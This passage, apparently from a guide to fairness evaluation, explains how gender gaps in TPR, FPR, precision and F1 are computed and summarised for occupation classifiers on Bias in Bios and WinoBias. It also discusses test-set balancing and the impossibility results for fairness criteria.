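Putting all neopronouns in one group would hide similar differences. In *GRUFF* (2026), a test of German pronouns, language models did far worse with "en" than with "xier". The researchers suspect this is because "en" is also part of many ordinary German words. English "they" is difficult for a different reason, which is that it can be singular or plural. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) found that the language model BERT separated singular from plural "they" less clearly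 than it separated "he" from plural "they". *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang et al., 2025) still lists this ambiguity as a difficulty for language models, along with the rarity of neopronouns in training data.

The main obstacle to measuring a TPR gap for nonbinary people is a shortage of real texts. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, searched for biographies with pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir", using the same search pattern as De-Arteaga and colleagues. They had to read 2,000 of the "they" biographies to find the ones that used the word for a single person. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 nonbinary biographies, with 21 compared with 10,677 for professors described as "she" in the same analysis. Each of those 21 biographies accounts for almost five percentage points of TPR.

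Testers can get more texts by rewriting existing ones. *ProText* (2026), a set of texts for testing whether models misgender people, includes "they" but no neopronouns. Eight people who often use neopronouns were consulted for the project and confirmed that search-and-replace could add these pronouns. Rewritten texts can show how a pronoun affects a model's output, but they may differ from what nonbinary people write about themselves.

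### How balancing the test set reversed a result

Women are close to half of the people in Bias in Bios, but 91% of its nurses and 15% of its surgeons. Orgad and Belinkov tested whether this imbalance affects the measurements. They trained an occupation classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and scored the classifier on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They balanced one version by repeating examples of the rarer gender (oversampling) and the other by dropping examples of the more common one (subsampling).

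The table shows the sum of absolute gaps over all 28 occupations and the gap correlation, which measures how closely an occupation's gap follows its share of women.

| | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap correlation, TPR | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gap correlation, FPR | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gap correlation, precision | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Sum of absolute gaps, TPR | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
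| Sum of absolute gaps, FPR | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sum of absolute gaps, precision | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |

The TPR and FPR results barely changed. A sum of 2.35 for TPR means an average absolute gap of about 8 percentage points per occupation. But the precision correlation changed sign. In occupations with many women, precision tended to be higher for women than for men on the original test set, but lower on the balanced sets. The researchers mark the change as statistically significant only for the subsampled set, although the oversampled result is similar.

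They also computed three measures that compare whole distributions of predictions or gold labels, with lower values meaning less bias. Independence, which measures departures from demographic parity, fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on both balanced sets, as expected when women and men have the same mix of occupations. Separation, which compares the predictions for women and men with the same gold label, fell from 2.27 to 0.23 and 0.35. Sufficiency, which compares the gold labels of women and men with the same prediction, fell from 1.94 to 0.74 with oversampling but rose to 9.15 with subsampling. A researcher could thus make the same classifier look more or less biased by choosing how to balance the test set.

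An invented example shows why precision reverses. A test set has 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses, and 10,000 women and 10,000 men in other occupations. The classifier has learned that nurses are usually women. It recognizes 80% of the female nurses and 60% of the male nurses, and wrongly labels 80 other women and 20 other men as nurses.

| | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
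| Female nurses labeled "nurse" | 720 of 900 | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 |
| Other women labeled "nurse" | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Precision for women | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Male nurses labeled "nurse" | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 |
| Other men labeled "nurse" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision for men | 75% | 96% | 75% |
| Precision gap | +15 points | −6 points | −25 points |
| TPR gap | +20 points | +20 points | +20 points |

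In the original test set, the classifier makes four times as many false positives among women as among men, but there are so many real female nurses that precision is still higher for women. Subsampling removes most of the female nurses and leaves the 80 false positives, so precision for women falls sharply. Oversampling adds copies of male nurses, which raises precision for men. Either way, the false positives now make precision lower for women than for men, despite women's higher TPR. The same happens for surgeons with the genders reversed. Together, such changes turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The arithmetic is the same for a newer model if it also overestimates how likely women are to be nurses.

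The TPR gap avoids this problem because the TPR for female nurses depends only on female nurses. If the classifier recognizes 80% of 900 female nurses, it will recognize about 80% of any 100 of them chosen at random. Orgad and Belinkov's figures still moved a little, probably because of which examples they happened to drop or repeat. Balancing can affect the FPR slightly more, because the FPR depends on everyone outside the class and balancing changes the mix of their occupations.

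In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) found equal opportunity more sensitive to class imbalance than a comparison of accuracy, but in a different sense from the one discussed here. They listed every possible set of results for 56 examples, treated all of them as equally likely, and looked at how each measure's values were distributed. In their most extreme case, each gender has only one positive example, so the TPR gap can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. Having few positive examples makes the TPR gap erratic, but balancing does not push it in a particular direction.

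### Which test set suits which question

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, because a test of a model's bias should not also measure the dataset's bias. The nurse example supports this recommendation, since precision on the original test set is higher for women, which hides the classifier's tendency to misclassify women as nurses.

But a recruiter who searches for nurses will see women and men in their real proportions. If these match the original test set, 75% of the men the classifier calls nurses are nurses, and the 96% measured on the oversampled set would give the recruiter too much confidence in the tool. To predict how often users will be misled, a tester should use the population the system will be used on. The original Bias in Bios test set may not be close enough, because people with online biographies differ from the applicants to a particular hospital.

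Subsampling also wastes data. The test part of Bias in Bios has only about 34 female rappers, so balancing the rappers means discarding around 280 men, which makes the men's TPR less certain without improving the estimate for women. Balancing the dietitians means dropping 86% of the examples. Oversampling keeps everyone but repeats each female rapper about nine times, and software that counts the copies as separate people will overstate how reliable the result is. Giving more weight to the rarer gender has the same effect as oversampling without creating copies.

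For the TPR gap, it is usually best to use the whole original test set, since balancing it gains almost nothing. Testers who split their own data should keep the share of women in each occupation the same in every part, as Cheng and colleagues did. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only the mix of occupations the same, so the number of women in a small occupation's test set depended partly on chance. For the precision gap, a balanced or weighted set better shows what the classifier has learned about gender, while a sample of real applicants better shows what recruiters will experience. If the two gaps have opposite signs, a tester should report both, along with the number of women and men in each class.

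## Computing the gaps in TPR, FPR, precision and F1

TPR, FPR, precision and F1 are all computed from the same four counts, but a classifier can have a large gender gap in one and almost none in another, mostly because their formulas have different denominators. For example, its TPR for surgeons may be 20 percentage points lower for women than for men while its FPRs are almost identical. Its TPRs and FPRs may also be equal for women and men while its precision differs widely.

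### The four formulas

A tester applies each formula to one class and one gender at a time, such as the class "surgeon" and the gender "woman". In the table, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. *Y* is a person's gold label, *Ŷ* is the classifier's predicted label and *G* is the person's gender.

| Measure | From counts | As a probability, for class *y* and gender *g* |
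|---|---|---|
| TPR | TP / (TP + FN) | P(*Ŷ* = *y*, given *Y* = *y* and *G* = *g*) |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | P(*Ŷ* = *y*, given *Y* ≠ *y* and *G* = *g*) |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | P(*Y* = *y*, given *Ŷ* = *y* and *G* = *g*) |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2 × P(*Ŷ* = *y* and *Y* = *y*, given *G* = *g*) / [P(*Ŷ* = *y*, given *G* = *g*) + P(*Y* = *y*, given *G* = *g*)] |

*Classification* points out that precision swaps the event and the condition in the TPR. The TPR is the chance that a surgeon gets the label "surgeon", while precision is the chance that someone with that label is a surgeon. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one. With a precision of 100% and a TPR of 10%, F1 is only 18%.

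Suppose a test set has 10,000 women and 10,000 men. It includes 1,000 surgeons, of whom 15% are women, as in Bias in Bios.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons labeled "surgeon" (TP) | 90 | 680 |
| Surgeons labeled something else (FN) | 60 | 170 |
| Others labeled "surgeon" (FP) | 30 | 170 |
| Others labeled something else (TN) | 9,820 | 8,980 |

These counts give the following rates and gaps:

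| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90 / 150 = 60% | 680 / 850 = 80% | −20 points |
| FPR | 30 / 9,850 = 0.3% | 170 / 9,150 = 1.9% | −1.6 points |
| Precision | 90 / 120 = 75% | 680 / 850 = 80% | −5 points |
| F1 | 180 / 270 = 67% | 1,360 / 1,700 = 80% | −13 points |

All four gaps are negative, but a negative FPR gap means fewer errors for women. Together, the TPR and FPR gaps show that the classifier predicts "surgeon" less often for women than for men, both among surgeons and among non-surgeons.

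When a classifier assigns a label more often, TPR and precision can move in opposite directions. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) saw this with DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* They rewrote the biographies so that everyone had the same gender words and the first name Camille. Classifiers trained on these texts labeled more women as surgeons and as physicians, the two occupations the researchers examined closely. For surgeons, men's advantage in TPR shrank, but their advantage in precision grew.

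When a classifier makes more predictions, its precision falls only if the extra predictions are correct less often than the earlier ones. This is common, since a classifier usually labels the clearest cases first. The researchers' explanation is that precision falls by definition, which is not strictly true.

### Differences and ratios

A tester can divide one gender's score by the other's instead of subtracting, as Orgad and Belinkov note. In the surgeon example, the FPRs differ by only 1.6 points, but the classifier mislabels men as surgeons about six times as often as women. The ratio is usually more informative for rare errors like these.

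A ratio can also mislead, because it depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. If the TPR is 98% for women and 99% for men, the ratio of the TPRs is 0.99, which suggests near equality. But the classifier misses 2% of the positive cases among women and 1% among men, so the ratio of the miss rates is 2. The difference is one percentage point either way, and only its sign changes. Ratios are also unstable when the counts are small. One more false positive can double the ratio of women's FPR to men's, and if men have no false positives, the ratio is undefined.

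To estimate how many people a gap affects, the tester needs the difference. If the classifier recognized female surgeons at the men's rate, it would find 20% of 150, or 30, more of them. To see how the classifier changes the mix of women and men, the tester needs the ratio. A proof by De-Arteaga and colleagues relies on this relationship:

women per man among correctly labeled surgeons = women per man among all surgeons × (TPR for women / TPR for men)

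In the example, there are 0.176 women per man among all surgeons. Multiplying this by the ratio of women's TPR to men's, 60% / 80%, gives 0.132 women per man among those the classifier recognizes. Women are therefore 15% of all surgeons but 12% of the recognized ones. If the TPRs were 20% and 40%, the difference would still be −20 points, but women's share of the recognized surgeons would fall to 8%. Publishing the rates for both genders lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

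### Why FPR gaps look tiny with many classes

Orgad and Belinkov measured TPR and FPR gaps on the original Bias in Bios test set. The absolute TPR gaps sum to 2.35, while the absolute FPR gaps sum to only 0.08, or about 0.3 percentage points per occupation. These small FPR gaps do not mean that the classifier treated women and men almost equally when it made false positives.

When the classifier labels a surgeon as a dentist, the TPR for surgeons falls and the FPR for dentists rises. The denominator of that TPR is the number of surgeons, while the denominator of that FPR is the number of people who are not dentists. With 28 equally large occupations, the second denominator is 27 times the first, so the average FPR is 1/27 of the average miss rate. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of the people in each occupation has an average FPR of about 0.7%.

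The sum of 2.35 is about 29 times 0.08, close to the 27 expected from this calculation. The match is partly luck, since the occupations in Bias in Bios differ greatly in size and the gaps need not shrink by exactly the same factor as the rates.

Even a small FPR can mean many errors. In the surgeon example, the men's FPR of 1.9% amounts to 170 false positives, which is also the number of male surgeons the classifier misses. If the classifier had the same FPR for women, it would label about 183 women who aren't surgeons as surgeons, rather than 30.

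With two classes, the FPR gap is no smaller than the TPR gap. Suppose a classifier must label everyone either a surgeon or a physician. Any surgeon it misses becomes a false positive for "physician", so

FPR for physicians = 1 − TPR for surgeons

This holds separately for women and for men. Subtracting the men's equation from the women's removes the 1, which leaves

FPR gap for physicians = −(TPR gap for surgeons)

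Consider a classifier that labels each person either a surgeon or a physician. If it recognizes 70% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, the TPR gap for surgeons is −10 points. It mislabels the other 30% of female surgeons and 20% of male surgeons as physicians, so the FPR gap for physicians is +10 points. Each class's FPR gap is the other class's TPR gap with the sign reversed, so reporting both TPR gaps also gives both FPR gaps. This doesn't hold if the classifier can also answer "unclear", as many language models do unless the prompt forbids it.

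An FPR gap from a two-class task is not comparable with one from a 28-class task. Park and colleagues found a gap of 26 points in detecting sexist tweets, about 90 times the average FPR gap in Bias in Bios, but much of the difference comes from the number of classes.

### How base rates affect F1

F1 depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier's error rates. Let *b* be the share of women who are surgeons. As a share of all women, the true positives are TPR × *b*, because the classifier recognizes a fraction TPR of the female surgeons, and the false positives are FPR × (1 − *b*). The true positives and false negatives add up to *b*, because together they are all the female surgeons.

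The denominator of F1 is 2TP + FP + FN, which we can regroup as (TP + FP) + (TP + FN). Substituting the shares gives

F1 = 2 × TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*) + *b*)

The table shows what happens to a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% as the base rate falls.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| 10% | 0.640 | 0.711 |
| 1% | 0.139 | 0.237 |

If 10% of women and 50% of men belong to the class, the F1 gap is −15 points even though women and men have the same TPR and FPR. Because a smaller share of women belong to the class, the same FPR produces more false positives per true positive for women, which lowers their precision and therefore their F1.

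F1 can also hide gaps in TPR and FPR. Suppose half of each gender belongs to the class, and the classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% for women, against 90% and 18% for men. The TPR gap is −10 points and the FPR gap is −13 points, but F1 is 0.865 for both genders. Compared with women, the classifier finds a larger share of the men who belong to the class but also wrongly includes a larger share of those who don't, and the two effects cancel out in F1.

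To remove the effect of the base rates, a tester can put the same *b* into the formula for both genders. In the surgeon example, 1.5% of the women and 8.5% of the men are surgeons. With a common base rate of 5%, the F1 gap shrinks from −13 points to −2, so most of the original gap came from the different base rates. The same adjustment changes the precision gap from −5 points to +22. Orgad and Belinkov found a similar reversal when they balanced their test set.

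An F1 gap on an unbalanced test set is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. It is more useful on a balanced test set, where every class has the same base rate for women and men. Even then, the tester needs the TPR and FPR gaps to tell which kind of error causes the F1 gap.

### Comparing stereotypes in WinoBias

A test of gender bias can also compare examples that fit a stereotype with examples that break it. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the WinoBias test set for this purpose. Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", a system should link "he" to the physician.

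WinoBias has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, and each sentence appears once with a male pronoun and once with a female one. The stereotypes come from US labor statistics. Since 38% of physicians were women, a sentence in which "he" refers to the physician counts as stereotype-confirming, and the same sentence with "she" counts as stereotype-breaking. The bias score is F1 on the stereotype-confirming sentences minus F1 on the stereotype-breaking ones.

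Three coreference systems of that time had an average gap of 21.1 points. The gap was often larger on sentences that required world knowledge than on sentences where grammar indicated the answer. For the one neural system, it was 26.6 points on the first kind and 13.5 on the second.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) reports a gap of 6.63 points, averaged over ten training runs, for a RoBERTa-based system that had not been debiased. The paper pools both kinds of sentence, so the figure is not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, but it is well below the results for all three systems from 2018.

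The F1 in these results is a score for coreference systems, which group the words in a text that refer to the same person. It is the average of three scores for how well those groups match the correct ones, so the formula with *b* for the per-class F1 described above does not apply to it. Different base rates for women and men are also an unlikely cause of the gap, because WinoBias uses male and female pronouns equally often for every occupation.

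The stereotype gap can differ completely from a female-minus-male gap. The table shows an invented system's accuracy for two occupations.

| | "She" | "He" | Female minus male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| Carpenter | 70% | 90% | −20 points |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 0 |

This system is right on 90% of the stereotype-confirming sentences and 70% of the stereotype-breaking ones, a stereotype gap of 20 points. Averaged over both occupations, the female-minus-male gap is zero. Now suppose another system is right on 75% of sentences with "she" and 85% of sentences with "he", whatever the occupation. Its female-minus-male gap is −10 points, but its stereotype gap is zero. If there are equally many occupations of each kind, the relationship is

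stereotype gap = (average female-minus-male gap in mostly female occupations − average female-minus-male gap in mostly male occupations) / 2

A tester needs both figures to catch both patterns. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) reports them separately on WinoBias. Its gender gap probably has the opposite sign from the one used here, because it names male pronouns first. A separate gap for each occupation would show both patterns at once.

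The stereotype gap also does not reflect how strong a stereotype is. Women were 48% of salespeople and 52% of editors in the labor statistics, so WinoBias treats "she" as breaking a stereotype for a salesperson and confirming one for an editor. Carpenters count the same as salespeople, even though only 2% of carpenters were women.

Orgad and colleagues also treated WinoBias as a classification task with 40 occupations. The absolute TPR gaps summed to 4.88, about 41 times the sum of the absolute FPR gaps, which was 0.12. This ratio fits the explanation for Bias in Bios, since 40 equally large classes would give a ratio of 39.

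WinoBias sentences are deliberately difficult, so the gaps they produce are probably larger than those in everyday text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in a standard collection of ordinary texts, F1 fell by only 0.5 points for the neural system and 1.0 points for one of the others. They also warn that WinoBias can be used to show that a system is biased, but not that it is free of bias.

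### Why equal error rates force unequal precision

Anyone who wants a fair classifier might ask for zero gaps in TPR, FPR and precision. This is impossible for an imperfect classifier when the base rates differ, apart from a few degenerate cases. The proof is short. Among the people whom the classifier labels surgeons, the ratio of right to wrong labels is

precision / (1 − precision) = TP / FP = (TPR / FPR) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

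If women and men have the same TPR and the same FPR, and neither rate is zero, then TPR / FPR is the same for both. If their base rates *b* differ, *b* / (1 − *b*) differs too, so the gender with the higher base rate has the higher precision.

Precision can differ greatly between women and men even when TPR and FPR are equal. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.5% for both genders, and 1.5% of the women and 8.5% of the men in the test set are surgeons. Its precision is 71% for women and 94% for men, a gap of −23 points. A precision gap on such a test set does not by itself show that the classifier treats women and men with the same gold label differently.

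In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) applied the same relationship to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica had reported that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the company behind COMPAS replied that precision was about the same for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable, because FPR / TPR had to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

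The proof does not show which gap to accept. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, a higher FPR means that people who would not have reoffended receive harsher penalties on average. Fogliato and colleagues considered the possibility that recorded base rates are wrong because some people avoid arrest. If so, the conflict between the measures may be smaller or larger than it appears in the data.

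Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. They consider three conditions:

- Among the people in each group who receive a score of 70%, 70% really are positive, and likewise for every other score.
- People who really are positive have the same average score in each group.
- People who really are negative have the same average score in each group.

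A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately does not help much, because the data must still come close to one of those two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

On a balanced test set, women and men have equal base rates, so the gaps in TPR, FPR, precision and F1 can all be zero at once. But balancing the test set doesn't change the base rates among real applicants. If those differ, the gaps generally can't all be zero when the classifier is used in practice.

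### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Many fairness measures test one of three conditions, which *Classification* defines in terms of the prediction, the gold label and the group. For gender, they are:

| Condition | What it requires | Related gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The classifier gives each answer equally often to women and men | Gap in the share of each gender that the classifier puts in a class |
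| Separation | Among people with the same gold label, it gives each answer equally often to women and men | TPR gap and FPR gap |
| Sufficiency | Among people who get the same answer, each gold label is equally common for women and men | Precision gap |

Independence is another name for demographic parity. For a yes/no classifier, separation is the same as equalized odds, and equal opportunity is the half of it that concerns the TPR. F1 combines the TPR, which falls under separation, with precision, which falls under sufficiency, so the F1 gap does not fall under any single condition. Orgad and Belinkov's appendix gives the correct formula for sufficiency, but the wording beside it describes a different condition.

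In the surgeon example, the classifier labels 1.2% of the women and 8.5% of the men as surgeons, so the gap for independence is −7.3 points. The women's rate is 14% of the men's, and it would be only 18% with a perfect classifier. Even a perfect classifier would therefore fail the "80 percent rule", which some people connect with independence in discussions of US discrimination law. Under that rule, one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of another's.

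With more than two classes, equal TPRs are not enough for separation. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of both female and male surgeons, but labels the misclassified women as nurses and the misclassified men as dentists. The TPR gap for surgeons is zero, but separation fails because the predictions for surgeons still depend on gender.

The FPR gap can also mislead by appearing when the classifier treats women and men in the same occupation alike. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of both female and male dietitians as nurses and never mislabels anyone else as a nurse, so separation holds for the nurse label. If dietitians are 2% of the women who are not nurses but only 0.2% of the men who are not, the FPR for nurses is 0.2% for women and 0.02% for men. The gap comes entirely from the mix of other occupations. Orgad and colleagues describe separation as covering both the TPR and FPR gaps, which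 is true with two classes. With more than two, a tester should check which occupations the false positives come from before blaming the classifier for an FPR gap.

Independence conflicts with the other two conditions as well. For a yes/no classifier, the share of a gender that it puts in the class is

FPR + *b* × (TPR − FPR)

If the TPRs and FPRs are equal but the base rates differ, the share of people the classifier accepts also differs, unless TPR equals FPR. A classifier with equal TPR and FPR is useless, because it accepts people who belong to the class no more often than people who don't. With more than two classes, independence and separation can sometimes both hold. Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when the base rates differ, because if women and men received the same mix of answers, and those who received the same answer had the same mix of gold labels, then women and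 men would have the same mix of gold labels overall.

It is therefore usually necessary to choose between the conditions. In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) train with a penalty either for violating independence or for violating separation. They chose separation for their experiments.

Ordinary training tends to favor sufficiency. A model trained only for accuracy learns to estimate the probability of each answer, and *Classification* explains that the best possible estimates satisfy sufficiency but generally violate separation. Suppose a biography mentions a hospital and patients but leaves the occupation unclear. If most people with such biographies are nurses when the pronoun is "she" and surgeons when it is "he", the most accurate guess depends on the pronoun. A classifier that guesses this way will miss a larger share of female surgeons than of male surgeons.

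Critics of equal error rates use this to argue against separation, because enforcing separation can make a classifier less accurate for some groups than it could be. The textbook responds that separation draws attention to who is harmed by the mistakes. Reporting error rates by group also gives developers a reason to collect better data, which might reduce errors for the group with the higher error rate. In the hospital example, longer biographies might let the classifier identify the female surgeons without getting worse at recognizing the men.

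## Combining the gaps of many classes into one number

A classifier tested on Bias in Bios has 28 TPR gaps, one for each occupation. Another classifier will usually have smaller gaps for some occupations and larger ones for others, so it may be unclear which is fairer. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, illustrate this by comparing two classifiers' TPRs on biographies, broken down by gender and economic status. Researchers therefore condense the gaps into one number, but different methods can rank the same two classifiers differently.

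An invented classifier for three occupations shows why:

| | TPR for women | TPR for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Surgeons | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Teachers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

A gap of 0.20 is 20 percentage points. In the formulas below, *g* is the gap for one class, *C* is the number of classes, Σ means the sum over all classes, and abs means dropping any minus sign.

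| Summary | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | Σ *g* | 0.20 − 0.20 + 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | Σ abs(*g*) | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute gap | Σ abs(*g*) / *C* | 0.40 / 3 | 0.133 |
| RMS gap | √(Σ *g*² / *C*) | √(0.08 / 3) | 0.163 |
| Maximum gap | largest abs(*g*) | largest of 0.20, 0.20 and 0 | 0.20 |

### What each summary hides

The signed sum is zero because the gaps for nurses and surgeons cancel out. It can even move away from zero when the classifier improves. If developers halve the gap for nurses to +0.10 and change nothing else, the sum moves from 0 to −0.10. The signed sum is still useful for checking whether the classifier favors one gender on balance when every occupation counts equally.

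Orgad and colleagues define their summary as the sum of absolute gaps. Orgad and Belinkov follow the same method, but the formula in their appendix omits the absolute value and so adds up signed gaps. This is almost certainly a slip, since they write beside the formula that the sum quantifies "the absolute bias". But a programmer who copied the formula would get 0 for the three occupations instead of the correct 0.40. Much of the bias would also cancel out on Bias in Bios, where the TPR gap tends to favor women in mostly female occupations and men in mostly male ones.

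The sum of absolute gaps and the mean absolute gap avoid this cancellation, but they don't show whether the bias is spread out or concentrated. Suppose another classifier has a gap of −0.40 for surgeons and no gap for nurses or teachers. Its sum is still 0.40 and its mean is still 0.133, although female surgeons are much worse off. Its RMS gap, however, is 0.231, compared with 0.163 for the original classifier. The reason is that

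RMS gap² = (mean absolute gap)² + variance of the absolute gaps

If all the gaps are the same size, the variance is zero and the RMS gap equals the mean. The more unequal the gaps are, the further the RMS gap rises above the mean.

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues first used the RMS gap for this task in *What's in a Name?* (2019). They wanted a single score for comparing methods of reducing bias, and they chose the root mean square because they cared more about reducing large gaps than small ones. They also reported the maximum gap to show the worst case.

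For a simple neural network trained on the original biographies, Romanov and colleagues found an RMS gap of 0.173 and a maximum gap of 0.511. These figures imply that a single occupation contributed nearly a third of the sum of squared gaps. One of their methods for reducing bias lowered the RMS gap slightly, to 0.169, but left the maximum almost unchanged at 0.512, which the RMS gap alone would not show.

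The maximum gap has the opposite weakness, because it reflects only the class with the largest gap. If developers removed the gap for nurses, the maximum would still be 0.20. The maximum also depends on a single estimate, often for an occupation with few women or few men.

Of these summaries, only the signed sum shows which gender is worse off. If the gap were −0.20 for nurses and +0.20 for surgeons, the other four would not change, even though the classifier would now be better at recognizing male nurses and female surgeons. The gap correlation provides part of this missing information.

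### How the number and size of the classes affect the result

Adding or splitting classes can change the summary even if a classifier's gaps stay the same. The table shows the effect of adding 25 occupations with no gap to the test, or of splitting surgeons into two specialties that each have a gap of −0.20.

| | Original three | With 25 more occupations | With surgeons split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
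| Signed sum | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.133 | 0.014 | 0.150 |
| RMS gap | 0.163 | 0.053 | 0.173 |
| Maximum gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Sums from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare. Orgad and colleagues report a sum of 4.88 for WinoBias, about twice the 2.35 that Orgad and Belinkov report for Bias in Bios. But WinoBias has 40 occupations and Bias in Bios has 28, so the average absolute gap per occupation is only about 45% higher for WinoBias.

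Averages can instead hide a large gap among many small ones. If one of 28 occupations has a gap of 0.50 and the rest have none, the mean absolute gap is 0.018 and the RMS gap is 0.094. A large gap is less likely to be hidden when there are only two classes. Romanov and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and its RMS gap (0.299) was almost the same as its maximum gap (0.303).

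All of these summaries give every class the same weight, whatever its size. Bias in Bios has 84 times as many professors as rappers, but a gap of 0.10 in either class adds the same amount to the sum. Equal weighting also gives a lot of influence to the estimates for small classes, which are the least reliable, and chance errors tend to increase a sum of absolute gaps.

A tester can instead weight each gap by the number of people in the class. If a test set contains 100 nurses, 100 surgeons and 800 teachers, the weighted mean absolute gap is

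0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.04

The unweighted mean of 0.133 counts every occupation equally, while the weighted mean of 0.04 counts each occupation in proportion to the number of people in the test set who hold it. Weighting makes sense if the test set resembles the people the classifier will be used on. In Bias in Bios, professors would get 30% of the weight because so many web pages contain their biographies, which has little to do with how often recruiters search for professors.

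### Han and colleagues' two-step scheme

Han and colleagues show that most published summaries are versions of the same procedure. The procedure starts with a table of scores that has one row per class and one column per group, such as women and men. The tester combines the scores in each row into one number for that class, then combines the class numbers into a single number.

In the first step, the tester can work with the scores themselves, with gaps or with ratios. Han and colleagues recommend scores if the aim is to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, and gaps or ratios if the aim is to treat groups equally. The choice matters when a classifier gets worse. If the TPR for male surgeons fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the same as for female surgeons, the gap would disappear, although no woman would be better off. The lowest score would still be 0.60, so a tester who used scores would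 see no improvement.

Han and colleagues define the gap as the distance between a group's score and the average for the class, which also works for more than two groups. For nurses, women score 0.90 and men 0.70, so each group is 0.10 from the average of 0.80. Adding the two distances gives 0.20, the size of the female-minus-male gap, but averaging them gives 0.10. Someone comparing results from two papers needs to know which calculation each paper used.

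Either step can use a generalized mean. For *n* positive numbers *v*, this is

generalized mean = (Σ *v*ᵖ / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* determines how much the largest numbers count. For the absolute gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0, the results are:

| Exponent *p* | Generalized mean | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | Mean absolute gap |
| 2 | 0.163 | RMS gap |
| 4 | 0.181 | |
| 10 | 0.192 | |
| Infinity | 0.20 | Maximum gap |

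The RMS gap is therefore a compromise between the average and the worst case. The exponent does not have to be 2, and a tester who cared more about the worst-affected occupations could choose 4. In their experiments, Han and colleagues add up the distances within each class and then use an exponent of 2 across classes.

Lower scores are worse, so the exponent for combining scores should be negative to give them more weight. A competition for classifying toxic comments used an exponent of −5 to combine the scores of different groups. This exponent combines scores of 0.90 and 0.60 into 0.67, while their ordinary average is 0.75. An exponent of minus infinity gives the lowest score. Negative exponents don't work for gaps, because a gap of zero would mean dividing by zero. Signed gaps need to be converted to absolute values first, whatever the exponent.

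Han and colleagues also give a weighted version, but their formula contains a mistake. It requires the weights to add up to 1 but also divides by *n*, so with three equally weighted classes and an exponent of 1, it gives a third of the ordinary mean. The correct formula is (Σ *wv*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *w* is the weight of each class.

They recommend that anyone who publishes a summary should report:

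- statistics for the dataset, such as how many examples there are for each combination of class and group
- the performance measure, such as TPR
- whether the summary uses scores, gaps, ratios or something else
- how it combines groups, and why
- how it combines classes, and why

This checklist would prevent most misunderstandings about what a number means. It does not include the gaps themselves, but a table of 28 TPRs for women and 28 for men takes little space and lets readers calculate whichever summary they prefer.

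### Combining the classes before comparing women and men

The order of the two steps matters. If a tester first averages the TPRs over the three occupations for each gender, the average is 0.767 for both women and men, so the gap is zero. As with the signed sum, the gaps for nurses and surgeons cancel out.

Several papers report the overall TPR gap alongside the RMS gap. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the difference in TPR between male- and female-labeled examples. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023) uses the absolute value of that difference, so it doesn't show whether men or women have the higher TPR.

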